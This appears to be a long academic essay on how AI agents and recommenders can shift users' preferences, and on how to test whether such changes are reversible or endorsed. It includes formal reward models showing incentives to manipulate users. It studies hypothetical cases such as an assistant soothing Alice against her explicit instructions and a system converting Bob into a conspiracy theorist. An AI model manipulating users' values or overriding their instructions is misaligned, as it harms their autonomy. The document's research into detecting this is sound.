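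Mechanisms distinguish boosts from nudges more clearly, but the distinction isn't a moral one. Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, whose article appeared a few months before Sims and Müller's, set ethics aside and use the difference between changing $E$ and changing $R$ to predict which policy will work where. The difference can serve that purpose even if Sims and Müller are right. Grüne-Yanoff's *Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective* makes a more modest link to ethics. A nudge works whether or not people understand it, evaluate it or take part, so whoever proposes it must justify it. This doesn't make every boost permissible, but it explains why someone who wants to steer operators without their cooperation owes them more justification than someone offering a lesson they can refuse.

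In *The ethics of boost*, a response to Hertwig and colleagues, Bovens (2025) questions whether building competence is always better. One of his examples is an infographic about breast cancer screening. It shows that out of 200 women, four die of breast cancer without screening and three with it. Screening also leads to treatment for three women whose cancer would never have troubled them. Britain's National Health Service declined to publish the infographic, though its leaflet gives similar figures in words. Bovens suggests that a very clear presentation might put women off screening and so lead to more deaths. He says health officials must tell the truth but might reasonably "boost a bit less" to save a few more lives.

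Defenders of boosting reply that the infographic omits false alarms, where women get a worrying result but don't have cancer. They think this shows that people need to understand more about screening, and that neither the medical industry nor officials should make the trade-off for them. The reply is persuasive about who should decide, but the conflict Bovens describes remains, because well-informed people may still make choices that lead to more deaths. Good teaching by an agent can likewise lead people away from the outcome its designer wanted. Such teaching is also hard to undo, since a woman who has understood the figures can't simply unlearn them.

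Bovens also argues from nudges that people set up for themselves. The app one sec makes users wait a few seconds before opening an app they want to use less. Herzog and Hertwig report that it cut such openings by 57% after six weeks, and they count self-nudging as a boost because it gives people control over their surroundings. Bovens argues that if people can boost themselves by installing a nudge, they can also do so by letting a spouse plan healthier meals. By the same reasoning, Bovens says, an elected government could boost its citizens' joint capacities by nudging them, provided the nudges are transparent and easy to resist.

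It helps to ask whether a person can undo the influence at will. I can delete the app tonight or ask my spouse to stop, but I can't cancel a government's nudge on my own, even if I can resist it. Similarly, the robot arm's operator might ask the agent to hold them back whenever they drift away from tray A on tired afternoons. That is steering, and its effect may vanish when the agent is off, but the operator asked for it and can end it.

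Bovens concludes that labels such as "nudge" and "boost" offer little help with moral questions, which depend on the details of each policy. Defenders of the labels reply that policymakers can still use them to see what an approach assumes about people. Both points seem right. Knowing that an agent changed a skill rather than a goal helps a judge decide what to ask next, but it doesn't settle whether the change was acceptable, since a casino that gives blackjack lessons is also teaching a skill.

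### When a shift that fades still does harm

The shift in values that Rahman and colleagues measured had faded by the end of the next dilemma, but a decision made during such a shift can last longer. For example, someone with a job offer in another city could talk it over with a chatbot, resign from their current job ten minutes later, and return to their old values by that evening.

If someone makes one irreversible decision a month, and a shift in their preferences or goals lasts a day, the decision would fall on that day by chance about one time in thirty. Across a million such people, that would still be more than 30,000 decisions. The true number could be much larger, because people often consult an assistant when they are about to decide something.

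A delay can help if designers know how fast the shift fades. Suppose it halves every two days. After a week, about 9% of it would remain, so an assistant that had just discussed a resignation could suggest waiting a week before sending the letter. Waiting doesn't help when an offer expires tomorrow, or if the person does something in the meantime that keeps the influence going. In an experiment on the social network X, turning on the algorithmic feed shifted some of users' political views, but turning it off had no comparable effect in the other direction.

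### Withdraw, wait, retest and offer a way back

To test an agent for all three kinds of reversibility, researchers can start by withdrawing it from some operators, chosen at random, and leaving it with others. They can withdraw it from some after a week and from others after several months, because repeated influence may fade more slowly. They also need a baseline group of operators who have only ever practised alone.

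The comparison of homes and residents suggests also moving some of the agent's former operators to a fresh workstation and putting newcomers who have never used the agent at the old one. If the newcomers favour tray C more than newcomers elsewhere do, something about the workstation, such as the camera angle or a saved setting, is probably responsible. If the former operators still favour tray C at the fresh workstation, the operators themselves have probably changed.

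The experimenters then repeat the guaranteed-delivery test on the day of withdrawal, two weeks later and twelve weeks later. For example, the agent's former operators might at first send five fewer deliveries in ten to tray A than the baseline group, and four fewer after two weeks. If the gap kept shrinking by a fifth every two weeks, it would be about 1.3 by week twelve. If it is still 3.5, most of the shift has persisted, and more waiting may not remove it. The experimenters also test unaided skill on the same days, after the delivery test, hoping that it holds steady.

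Finally, the experimenter asks everyone who still favours tray C whether they want to go back to tray A, because operators who can't go back and operators who don't want to will make the same choices. The experimenter then offers all of them the means to return, which could include the facts about each tray, practice at tray A and the arm's original settings. Those who don't want to return can be offered pay to work at tray A for two weeks. When the pay stops, the experimenter repeats the delivery test.

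| Do they want to go back? | What happens when they try | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | They return to tray A at once | They can undo the shift at will |
| Yes | They return after practice or help | There is a way back, but deciding isn't enough |
| Yes | They still favour tray C | The tester hasn't found a way back |
| No | They favour tray A again after the paid weeks | There is a way back that they wouldn't have taken unprompted |
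| No | They still favour tray C after the paid weeks | The shift is stable, and this route doesn't reverse it |

The paid weeks could themselves create a liking for tray A, so the tester should ask operators why they now choose it. An operator who mentions the waiting colleague has probably recovered their old goal, but if they have just got used to tray A, their preference may have shifted a second time.

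## Asking whether the person endorses the change

Whether a person endorses a change in what they want depends on when someone asks and how much the person knows by then, so the test comes in at least four versions. Alice would say she is happy with wanting fast food, but she had asked her assistant to refuse those orders before it soothed her out of wanting to eat healthily. For the same reason, an operator who could go back to tray A and says they would rather not hasn't necessarily shown that the change was acceptable. In the table, the operator's colleague is waiting at tray A, and the agent pulled the arm toward tray C until the operator preferred it.

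| Version | Question | Alice | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | Before the change, do they want it? | No, she asked for the opposite | No |
| Later approval | After the change, are they glad of it? | Yes | Yes |
| Informed approval | Are they still glad once they know how it came about? | Depends on how she feels about having been soothed | Depends on whether they mind the pulling |
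| Reflective approval | Would they be glad after calm thought, with all the relevant facts? | Hard to say | Hard to say |

### Where the versions come from

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, defends the standard he and Richard Thaler proposed, that a nudge should leave people better off by their own judgement. Critics ask whether that means their judgement before the nudge or after it. The answer often doesn't matter, because people approve of the nudge both before and after. In one of Sunstein's examples, Edna, a professor, thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but hasn't got round to it, and she is pleased when the university starts enrolling everyone automatically. In another, Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on the packets finally get him to quit. Cases like Ted's may be common, since 70% of about 200 people Sunstein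 surveyed online said they had a self-control problem.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, reads the same standard as a test of reflective approval. The judge imagines asking the person after the nudge whether they approve, supposing they have all the evidence, unlimited time and no irrational habits of thought. Nobody can put a real person in that position, so the judge has to guess, and the guess depends on what the judge counts as irrational. Suppose a nudge gets someone to pay £200 a month into a pension instead of £140, and they care far less about their life at seventy than about their life now. A judge who thinks that attitude is irrational will leave it out of the imagined person and conclude that they approve, while a judge who thinks people may care about whatever they like will conclude that they don't.

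All four versions assume that people can approve or disapprove of their own desires. The standard account of this comes from Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. People want to have some desires and to be rid of others, and Frankfurt calls these wants second-order desires. One of his examples is an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but desperately wants not to act on the craving. A willing addict has the same craving, is delighted with it, and would try to renew it if it faded. A third addict has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on. An operator who has drifted to tray C without thinking about it resembles this third addict, so a judge shouldn't count their lack of complaint as approval.

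Frankfurt was writing about free will and responsibility, and he places no restriction on where second-order desires come from. In a footnote, he supposes that someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He says the addict and that person may both be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who each flick a switch for the same light are both fully responsible for turning it on. Similarly, even if Alice's approval is sincerely her own, the designers are still responsible for the assistant that brought it about.

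Informed approval owes most to the philosopher John Christman. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the fact that nobody is self-made, so a desire can be someone's own even though other people helped to form it. What matters is how the person stood toward its formation. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which in plainer words are:

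1. The person didn't resist the development of the desire when they paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention.
2. Their lack of resistance didn't come from something that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Their reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Not resisting a desire is weaker than approving of it, and Christman's conditions concern the time when the desire was forming. Someone judging the change later has to tell the person how the desire formed and ask what they think of it. In a later essay, *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman addresses the worry that accounts like his demand more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Designers can help if their agent keeps records. Few operators could say how often the arm pulled them toward tray C, but they could check the log.

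### When the influence produces the approval

The main difficulty is that a change can produce the approval it receives, as Sunstein's own examples show. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she is content and has no interest in switching. If the employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have been just as content. Mary had no preference until the default created one, so the employer can't use her approval afterwards to choose between the plans.

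Sunstein accepts this. He thinks that in such cases the employer has to look directly at people's welfare, or at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. He still finds later approval a useful test for ruling some changes out. If an employer rearranges the cafeteria to promote salad and the staff hate the salad, the change fails the test. But he concedes that passing it by altering what people prefer is little comfort, and he recalls the last lines of Orwell's *1984*, in which the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

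Someone can also have a preference before the nudge and lose it afterwards. Pettigrew discusses an objection that Sunstein himself raised in a 2019 paper with L. A. Paul. A government nudges a person who would rather stay childless into adopting, and the person bonds so strongly with the child that they can't imagine life without the child. They are glad of the nudge, but it still seems wrong.

More information wouldn't necessarily help. In another of Pettigrew's cases, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she could avoid by waiting three months. But if she doesn't wait, she will come to love that particular child and won't wish she had had a different one. She can know all this in advance, without being deceived, and her future gladness is still a bad reason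 to conceive now.

People can also talk themselves into approving of a change. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the social theorist Jon Elster, is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this adaptive preference formation, in which people stop wanting what they can't have without intending to or noticing. He contrasted it with character planning, in which people deliberately work on their own desires. An agent that makes the arm sluggish on the way to tray A exploits this tendency to adapt, so a judge should make tray A easy to reach again before asking whether the operator endorses the change. If the operator then goes back to tray A, they had approved of tray C only because tray A was hard to reach.

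Telling Alice the whole story might change her answer. She could be furious to learn that her assistant had found reassurance more rewarding than encouragement. She could also say that she used to worry too much and is grateful. In that case the judge can't tell whether her conclusion is sound or whether the soothing also changed her view of worrying. Giving her more time to reflect may not help, because she will judge the change by the values she has now.

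Christman's conditions are harder for the assistant to satisfy. Alice's request shows that she would have resisted at the start, so the first condition fails. If she stopped resisting because soothing kept her from thinking about her health, the second fails too. But calm people sometimes think more clearly, so a judge also has to find out whether the reassurance was true. If Alice's diet is dangerous, the assistant has given her a false belief, and someone should correct it before asking whether she approves of the change.

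Endorsement is harder to judge when the change is slow. Suppose the assistant shifts Alice's preferences in a hundred small steps. She would approve of each step just before it happened, because it would be so close to what she already wanted, but the whole change would have horrified her on the first day. The judge should therefore ask her about the whole change and compare her answer with a record of what she said before it began.

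### What goes wrong with advance approval alone

If later approval is this easy to produce, we might count only the approval people gave beforehand. But much good education would fail that test. Very few ten-year-olds ask a school to make them enjoy algebra, and the student who took a music class to pass an exam and came out loving Bach never asked for that change.

A person's initial preferences can also be bad. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that followed his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would have questioned them later. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate being one. An assistant that pushed him into poetry would have his approval at first but lose it once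 he became a poet.

Requiring approval both before and after the change would give the right answer about Alice, the adoptive parent and the unhappy poet. But it would reject the music class, because the student didn't want to love Bach beforehand. Relaxing the rule to accept the music class would also accept Alice's assistant, since the student and Alice both went from not wanting the change to being glad of it.

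Carroll and colleagues make this point with a formal model in which an AI system can turn Bob, who never wants to see conspiracy videos, into a conspiracy theorist who would always want to see them. They show that the same influence can look desirable in a different story with exactly the same mathematical structure. If the videos were replaced with novels, for instance, many people would approve of the influence. Knowing only who approves, and when, therefore isn't always enough to tell good influence from bad. Two proposals would repair the test by taking into account how the change happened.

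### Asking people which methods they accept

Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference about preferences. Meta-preferences concern what people want to want, now or in the future. A recovering alcoholic, for example, may want never to want a drink again. Preference-change preferences concern how people's preferences form. Someone may be happy for a friend to argue them out of a political opinion but not for a hypnotist to remove it, even if the result would be the same.

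The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let

$$e_\theta(\theta_0\to\theta_1,\,h)$$

be 1 if a person with preferences $\theta$ approves of moving from preferences $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ by method $h$, and 0 if they don't. Advance approval sets $\theta=\theta_0$ and later approval sets $\theta=\theta_1$. An agent that can choose $\theta_1$ can therefore also choose who does the judging. A preference-change preference is the way the answer depends on $h$, and people can often state it without knowing what $\theta_1$ will be. A student can agree to hear a lot of music and to argue about it with a teacher, without knowing what they will end up loving. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their own model can't express such preferences directly, because it scores events and has no way to score a move from one set of preferences to another.

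Alice could have said at the outset that the assistant may tell her the truth about food, remind her of her plan and argue with her. She would presumably have refused to let it calm her down just to make her a more satisfied user. The change therefore fails because of how it was made, even if she is content now. It would have passed if she had relaxed after reading good evidence that her diet was fine. The operator might likewise accept an agent that exaggerates the lag or tells them which tray has more room, but refuse one that pulls the arm until they like tray C.

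People won't think of every method in advance, so a judge needs a default for the ones they miss. Franklin and colleagues report an argument by the philosopher Ben Colburn that hidden influence is wrong because it keeps people from understanding why they have their preferences. This suggests treating a method as refused if it works only while the person is unaware of it. That rule would allow exaggerating the lag, since an operator who knows about the exaggeration can still learn from it.

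An agent could get around this proposal by first changing someone's preferences about methods. For example, it could get Alice to enjoy being soothed and then ask her permission to continue. To guard against this, a judge can rely on what she said before she met the assistant, and let her revise it only after she has spent some time away from the assistant. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, an assistant shouldn't stop playing the pop songs someone loves just because they vaguely wish they were the sort of person who likes opera.

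They also note that theories of what people "really" want usually give most authority to calm, informed, unhurried thought, but some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. Anyone who wants to know what a person would approve of on reflection should first ask which states of mind that person trusts.

### Asking whether the person could steer the change

In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, Ammann judges a change in someone's values by how much control they had over the process. The change is illegitimate if they couldn't determine and correct its course themselves, or if something significantly impeded them from doing so. In one of Ammann's examples, an assistant gets better at predicting what its user will order by narrowing their tastes until they always ask for burger and fries. The user may enjoy every burger, but they had no real part in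 how their tastes changed, and no one needs to have intended the change.

Alice could have told her assistant to stop at any time, but the assistant removed the worry that would have prompted her to. It also acted against her explicit instructions. By Ammann's criterion, the change is illegitimate. The operator's case depends on what they know and what they can switch off. They can push back against a pull, but if they think the arm is just sluggish, they have no reason to suspect that anything is steering them. If an operator asks the agent to hold them back from tray C on afternoons when they are tired, and can cancel the arrangement, their case easily meets the criterion.

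The music student's change looks more acceptable if we ask whether they could resist it than if we ask whether they approved it in advance. They didn't choose to love Bach, but they could argue with the teacher, stop listening, or find fugues dull and still pass the exam. They would have had less room to do so if the teacher had graded enthusiasm. This gives teachers and designers a practical aim, because they can leave people room to resist without knowing what anyone will come to prefer.

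Control comes in degrees, though, and its two parts, determining a change and being able to correct it, can conflict. Someone may check into a clinic that keeps their car keys for a month so that they can't back out on the third day. They determine the change by giving up the power to correct it. It seems right to accept this if they agreed with a clear head and the arrangement has an end date. Children are a harder case, since they control little of their own upbringing, yet most of it is fine.

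A comment on Ammann's essay suggests instead judging what an AI system did by the preferences its user would have had without it. Nobody can ask that hypothetical user, but a trial's control group contains similar people. A tester could show operators who practised alone exactly what the agent did to the others and ask whether they would want the same. The agent would have had no chance to influence their answer. The comment grants that this standard may rule out good changes that would never have happened without the AI. People who have never cared for Bach, for example, may not see the point of learning to.

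### Approval and regret in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for this kind of harm in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and Claude models classified the conversations so that no person had to read private chats. The researchers distinguish three things that can go wrong, using the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest.

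- The person comes to hold a distorted belief, for instance that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- They know what the forest is, but the conversation presses them into a value judgement that isn't authentically theirs, such as that economic needs should come first.
- They know what the forest is and want to protect it, but they let the assistant write their public comment, and the comment doesn't express their view. The action is at odds with their values.

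A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for harm. They rated it severe if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion or the user relied entirely on the assistant for moral judgement. Separately, they looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

| What went wrong | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
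|---|---|---|
| Distorted belief | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Inauthentic value judgement | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action at odds with the person's values | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These shares are small, but 0.076% of a hundred million conversations a day would be 76,000. The problem was also concentrated where values matter most. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

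The cases of regret mostly involve people who asked Claude what to write to a partner, an ex or a relative, sent the message, and came back upset. Some wrote "It wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their own intuition. But some people who had adopted false beliefs ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them kept those beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues studied what users thought at the time using a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, of all three kinds, got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Ratings were also above average where there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average where there were signs of an inauthentic value judgement or action, partly because the researchers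 often identified those cases by the user's regret.

So a thumbs up is poor evidence that a conversation left someone's beliefs and values intact. Regret is better evidence, but people feel it only if something prompts them to. Someone who sends a love letter they didn't write and gets a date may never regret it, even though the words were no more their own than those of the person who sent one and got blocked.

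Transcripts leave out most of what an endorsement test needs. Each one covers a single conversation, so it doesn't show what the person valued a month earlier or whether they had second thoughts a month later. People who regret taking an assistant's advice may not go back and say so, which could be why the search found no actual cases of inauthentic value judgements. Ratings come only from people who choose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

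Another problem would remain even with longer records. Sharma and colleagues measure actions and judgements against the person's own values, so if an assistant has lastingly changed those values, the person's actions will match them again. When Alice orders a burger today, she acts on what she now cares about, and a classifier reading that chat would not flag it. To detect the change, someone would have to compare the chat with her original request and decide which of the two represents what she wants.

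Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats reliance on Claude as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if they have said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account. The standard works fairly well here because letting Claude write some code usually doesn't change the values a person would use to judge that reliance. It is much less reliable when the influence is on those values, as it was with Alice.

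### What to ask, when to ask it and how much it counts

A person's later disapproval of a change deserves more weight than their later approval. An influence that changes what people want tends to make them glad of the change, whether or not the influence was acceptable. As an invented example, suppose half the changes an agent causes are acceptable and half aren't. Afterwards, 95% of people approve of the acceptable changes and 80% approve of the others. If a person approves, the probability that their change was unacceptable falls only from 50% to 46%. If they disapprove, it rises to 80%.

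| When to ask | What to ask | How much the answer counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first session | What are you trying to do, and why? Which ways of influencing you would you accept? | A lot on methods. Less on results, which people often can't foresee |
| During the work | Do you know what the agent is doing? Can you stop it? | A no counts heavily against the agent. Check a yes by having them stop it |
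| Just after the change | Are you glad of it? | A yes counts for little and a no for much more |
| After showing them the agent's records, with the old option open again | Are you still glad? Would you let it do the same to a friend? | A yes counts for more, especially if they accepted these methods beforehand |
| After some weeks without the agent | The same questions again | More than any earlier answer about whether they are glad |

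The agent shouldn't ask these questions itself, since it could influence the answers. The question about a friend is there because people may excuse something done to them that they would object to if it were done to a friend.

When the answers conflict, we should usually judge the change by how it was brought about. The music student accepted lessons and arguments they could have resisted, and is still glad after hearing how the teacher went about it. That is enough, even though they never asked to love Bach. The operator refused to let the agent pull them toward another tray, but it did so anyway, so their later contentment doesn't excuse the designers. Alice's later contentment doesn't excuse them either.

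The assistant can now tell Alice what happened, show her the request she made at the start, and ask what she wants it to do. If it quietly steered her back to salads instead, it would be shifting her preferences a second time without her agreement.

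## Why an agent optimizing for reward comes to shift preferences

Alice's assistant can learn to change her preferences without anyone intending it, if its training gives it a higher score once her preferences have changed. Teaching her skills can also raise the score, so whether the assistant teaches her or shifts her goals depends on which raises the score more over the period it plans for.

Suppose the agent that shares control of the robot arm earns a point for each object that lands in the tray the operator is aiming for, at one object a round. Teaching the operator about the lag takes five rounds, during which half the objects land, and from then on 90% do. Moving the operator to tray C, which is easier to reach, takes one round at 50%, and from then on 80% land. Over $H$ rounds, with $H$ at least 5, the expected totals are

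$$\text{teach}=5(0.5)+0.9(H-5)=0.9H-2,\qquad \text{shift}=0.5+0.8(H-1)=0.8H-0.3$$

| Rounds the agent plans for | Leave the operator alone | Teach | Shift the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| 17 | 8.5 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 23.7 |

In 10 rounds, shifting the partner's preferences scores higher than teaching the partner skills. The two tie at 17 rounds, and teaching scores higher in 30. The score does not record which of the two the agent did.

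Planning further ahead favours teaching here only because a taught operator ends up with the higher success rate. If the success rate for tray C were also 90%, shifting would stay ahead by 1.6 points however long the two worked together. An agent that plans over an infinite horizon but discounts later scores by a factor of $\gamma$ per round would choose teaching only when $\gamma^4>0.75$, or $\gamma$ above about 0.93. With $\gamma=0.9$, it would shift the operator's preference to tray C even if they were going to share the arm for ten years.

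### When the person keeping score changes

These totals add up points without asking which operator awarded them, the one who wanted tray A or the one who wants tray C. To make that question explicit, Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper that introduced Alice, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. That model has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward version is

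$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

where $S$ is the set of states of the world, $A$ the agent's actions, and $\Theta$ the set of states of mind the person can be in. The rule $T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$ gives the chance of each new state of the world and of mind, and $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the score that a person in state of mind $\theta$ gives to a step. Here $\theta$ covers anything that affects the person's evaluation, so beliefs and moods count along with preferences.

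The same step can get different scores from different states of mind, and the model doesn't say whose score should count. The paper compares eight answers. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning mostly add up clicks as they come in, so the user of the moment does the scoring:

$$U_{\text{RT}}=R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)$$

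Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. It seems respectful because it scores each recommendation by the person's current preferences. The example of Bob shows the problem. At first he never wants to see conspiracy videos, so he scores the first such recommendation at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. If the system stops recommending them, his original preferences return. Suppose leaving the original Bob alone earns 10 a step, the figure Carroll and colleagues use in a matching example about a personal trainer.

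| Steps the system plans for | Leave Bob alone | Recommend conspiracy videos every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third step on, converting Bob pays.

One objection to the example is that if Bob truly hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would score that first video at −10,000. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to match, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely. Even if we accept the original numbers, concluding that Bob should be converted because he gains more than he loses assumes that 100 points from the convert are worth the same as 100 points from the man he used to be, which philosophers and economists dispute. A recommender that counts clicks has this assumption built in, even if no one at the company has thought about it.

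Real-time reward can even favour influence that the person rejects in every state of mind. In another of the paper's examples, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0 in one state, and at 25 and 20 in the other. They prefer being left alone in both states, but influence moves them into the higher-scoring state and keeps them there. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An agent rewarded with star ratings would have the same reason to make strict raters more generous.

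In a third example, a robot and a person cook together in a video game where each dish takes three onions and one plate. The person enjoys delivering either onions or plates, and doing a job makes them like it more. A person who likes delivering onions can enjoy three deliveries per dish, but one who likes delivering plates can enjoy only one. A robot that maximizes the person's reward therefore gains by standing in front of the plates until someone who prefers plates gives in and starts carrying onions. No one ran this as an experiment, but blocking the plates closely resembles making the arm sluggish on the way to tray A.

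### A theorem about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues take as their baseline a policy that always does nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy $\pi^*$ changes the likely course of the person's states of mind:

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi^*)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Their Theorem 1 gives a condition under which real-time reward must create one. It covers finite settings without chance events, in which the person has two possible states of mind, natural ($\theta_N$) and influenced ($\theta_I$), and can't return from the second to the first. Let $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ be the average reward per step that a policy $\pi$ earns in the long run, starting from the state of the world $s$ and state of mind $\theta$. Let $s_0$ be the starting state, $s'$ the state just after the influence, and $\Pi_N$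 the set of policies that never influence the person. If some policy $\pi$ and some $\epsilon>0$ satisfy

$$\bar r(\pi,s',\theta_I)-\max_{\pi_N\in\Pi_N}\bar r(\pi_N,s_0,\theta_N)>\epsilon$$

then for a long enough horizon every best policy influences the person. In words, if the changed person yields even slightly more reward per step, a sufficiently far-sighted agent will change them.

The proof relies on the fact that the agent loses reward once when it changes someone but keeps gaining reward afterward. Suppose the agent loses 1,000 points by changing a user's taste, and the new taste earns it an extra 0.1 points per item. The agent recovers the loss after 10,000 items, or a little over three months at a hundred items a day.

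The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he reverts when the system stops, although simple addition gives the same result for him. Because $\theta$ includes beliefs, correcting an operator's estimate of the lag can count as influence, just as changing their goal does. The reasoning therefore suggests that a patient agent won't leave the operator as they are, but it doesn't predict that the agent will choose shifting their preferences over teaching them. That choice depends on numbers like the ones in the tray example.

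### Why no horizon is safe

Researchers had disagreed about whether designers could avoid the problem by making agents short-sighted. Some recommended short horizons to prevent influence, while others found cases where an agent that looks only one step ahead still has an incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two positions by separating three effects of horizon length.

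An agent trained with a short horizon can't learn some kinds of influence. If changing someone's politics takes fifty recommendations, a system trained on runs of ten will never learn to do it. But it will also never learn to teach a lesson that takes fifty steps, so shortening the horizon to prevent preference shifts also prevents some teaching.

The planning horizon also determines whether influencing someone gains the system more reward than it loses at first. For example, a system can convert Bob in one step but has no reason to unless it plans for at least three.

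Looking further ahead can also lead a system to avoid an influence, by revealing that it does damage. Clickbait is the standard example. Suppose a misleading headline gets 1 click now, against 0.7 for an honest one, but leaves readers so disillusioned that they click only 0.3 times per item from then on. A system that looks one step ahead picks the misleading headline. Over two steps, the misleading headline earns 1.3 clicks and the honest one earns 1.4, so a system that looks two steps ahead picks the honest one. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

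Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may introduce something worse. The paper describes a hypothetical recommender that drops clickbait at longer horizons but learns to make users addicted. It also gives an example in which influence earns more reward than doing nothing only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Influence loses 20 points over the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing earns 1 per step. Someone who tested this system at 5 steps and again at 20 would find no incentive to influence users and might well conclude that there was none in between.

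It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016 YouTube chose each recommendation separately, but aimed to maximize the watch time of the whole session. Such a system doesn't plan, yet its score for one video depends on everything the user watches next. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps deploying such a system, collecting data and retraining it, the system should end up behaving like one that plans ahead.

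### From incentive to behaviour

An incentive doesn't guarantee that an agent acts on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) studies systems that change their own future inputs, such as a recommender that changes who its users are, and separates three conditions that people often conflate. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

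When the agent may have ten rounds ahead of it, shifting the operator's goal would earn 0.7 points more than teaching, so the incentive to shift it is present. If the training algorithm counts only the current round, the incentive is hidden, and the agent will probably leave the operator's goal alone. A ten-round horizon reveals the incentive, but the agent may still not pursue it, because it trained too briefly or never happened to try pulling the operator toward tray C. A tester who sees no pulling can't tell which explanation is correct. Only the hidden incentive would be reassuring, since an agent that trained too briefly might start pulling after next month's update.

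Krueger and colleagues deal with this by building "unit tests", environments simple enough for the researchers to be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it. If a learner doesn't pursue the incentive, the training method has probably hidden it. They also warn that details of the training setup can reveal an incentive that a short horizon was supposed to hide.

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) looked for the incentive with a causal diagram. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a version of it. In the diagram, a recommender picks posts, the posts affect the user's next state, and that state affects how much reward later posts earn. Whenever a path runs from an agent's action through some quantity to its reward, the agent has an incentive to control that quantity. A recommender that maximizes the sum of its rewards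 therefore has an incentive to change its users.

A designer can draw such a diagram before building or training anything. However, it doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and the designer has to choose the boxes. For the arm, one path runs through the operator's goal and another through their estimate of the lag. If the designer draws a single box called "operator", the diagram can't distinguish teaching from goal-shifting.

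The path-based definition also excludes side effects, which the 2024 definition includes. For example, an agent rewarded only for being unpredictable has no path to its reward that runs through people's preferences, but its erratic behaviour may still change those preferences. The narrower definition is more useful for identifying the agent's motives, but someone worried about the operator would want the broader one.

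### A simulated recommender

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which a system did pursue the incentive. Users' preferences and the items on offer are directions around a circle, and a user gets more out of an item the closer it lies to their own direction. At each step the system shows a selection $s_t$, and the user with preferences $u_t$ picks item $x$ with probability

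$$P(x\mid s_t,u_t)\;\propto\;P(s_t=x)\,e^{\beta\,x^\top u_t}$$

Here $P(s_t=x)$ is how common the item is in the selection, and $x^\top u_t$ is how well it matches the user. The number $\beta$ sets how consistently users pick what suits them. When $\beta$ is low, they choose almost at random.

Users then adjust their preferences. They predict what the system will show them next and drift toward tastes it is likely to satisfy, while giving some weight to their current tastes. Someone whose feed contains only jazz has a reason to start liking jazz. The model comes from economics research on people who choose their own preferences.

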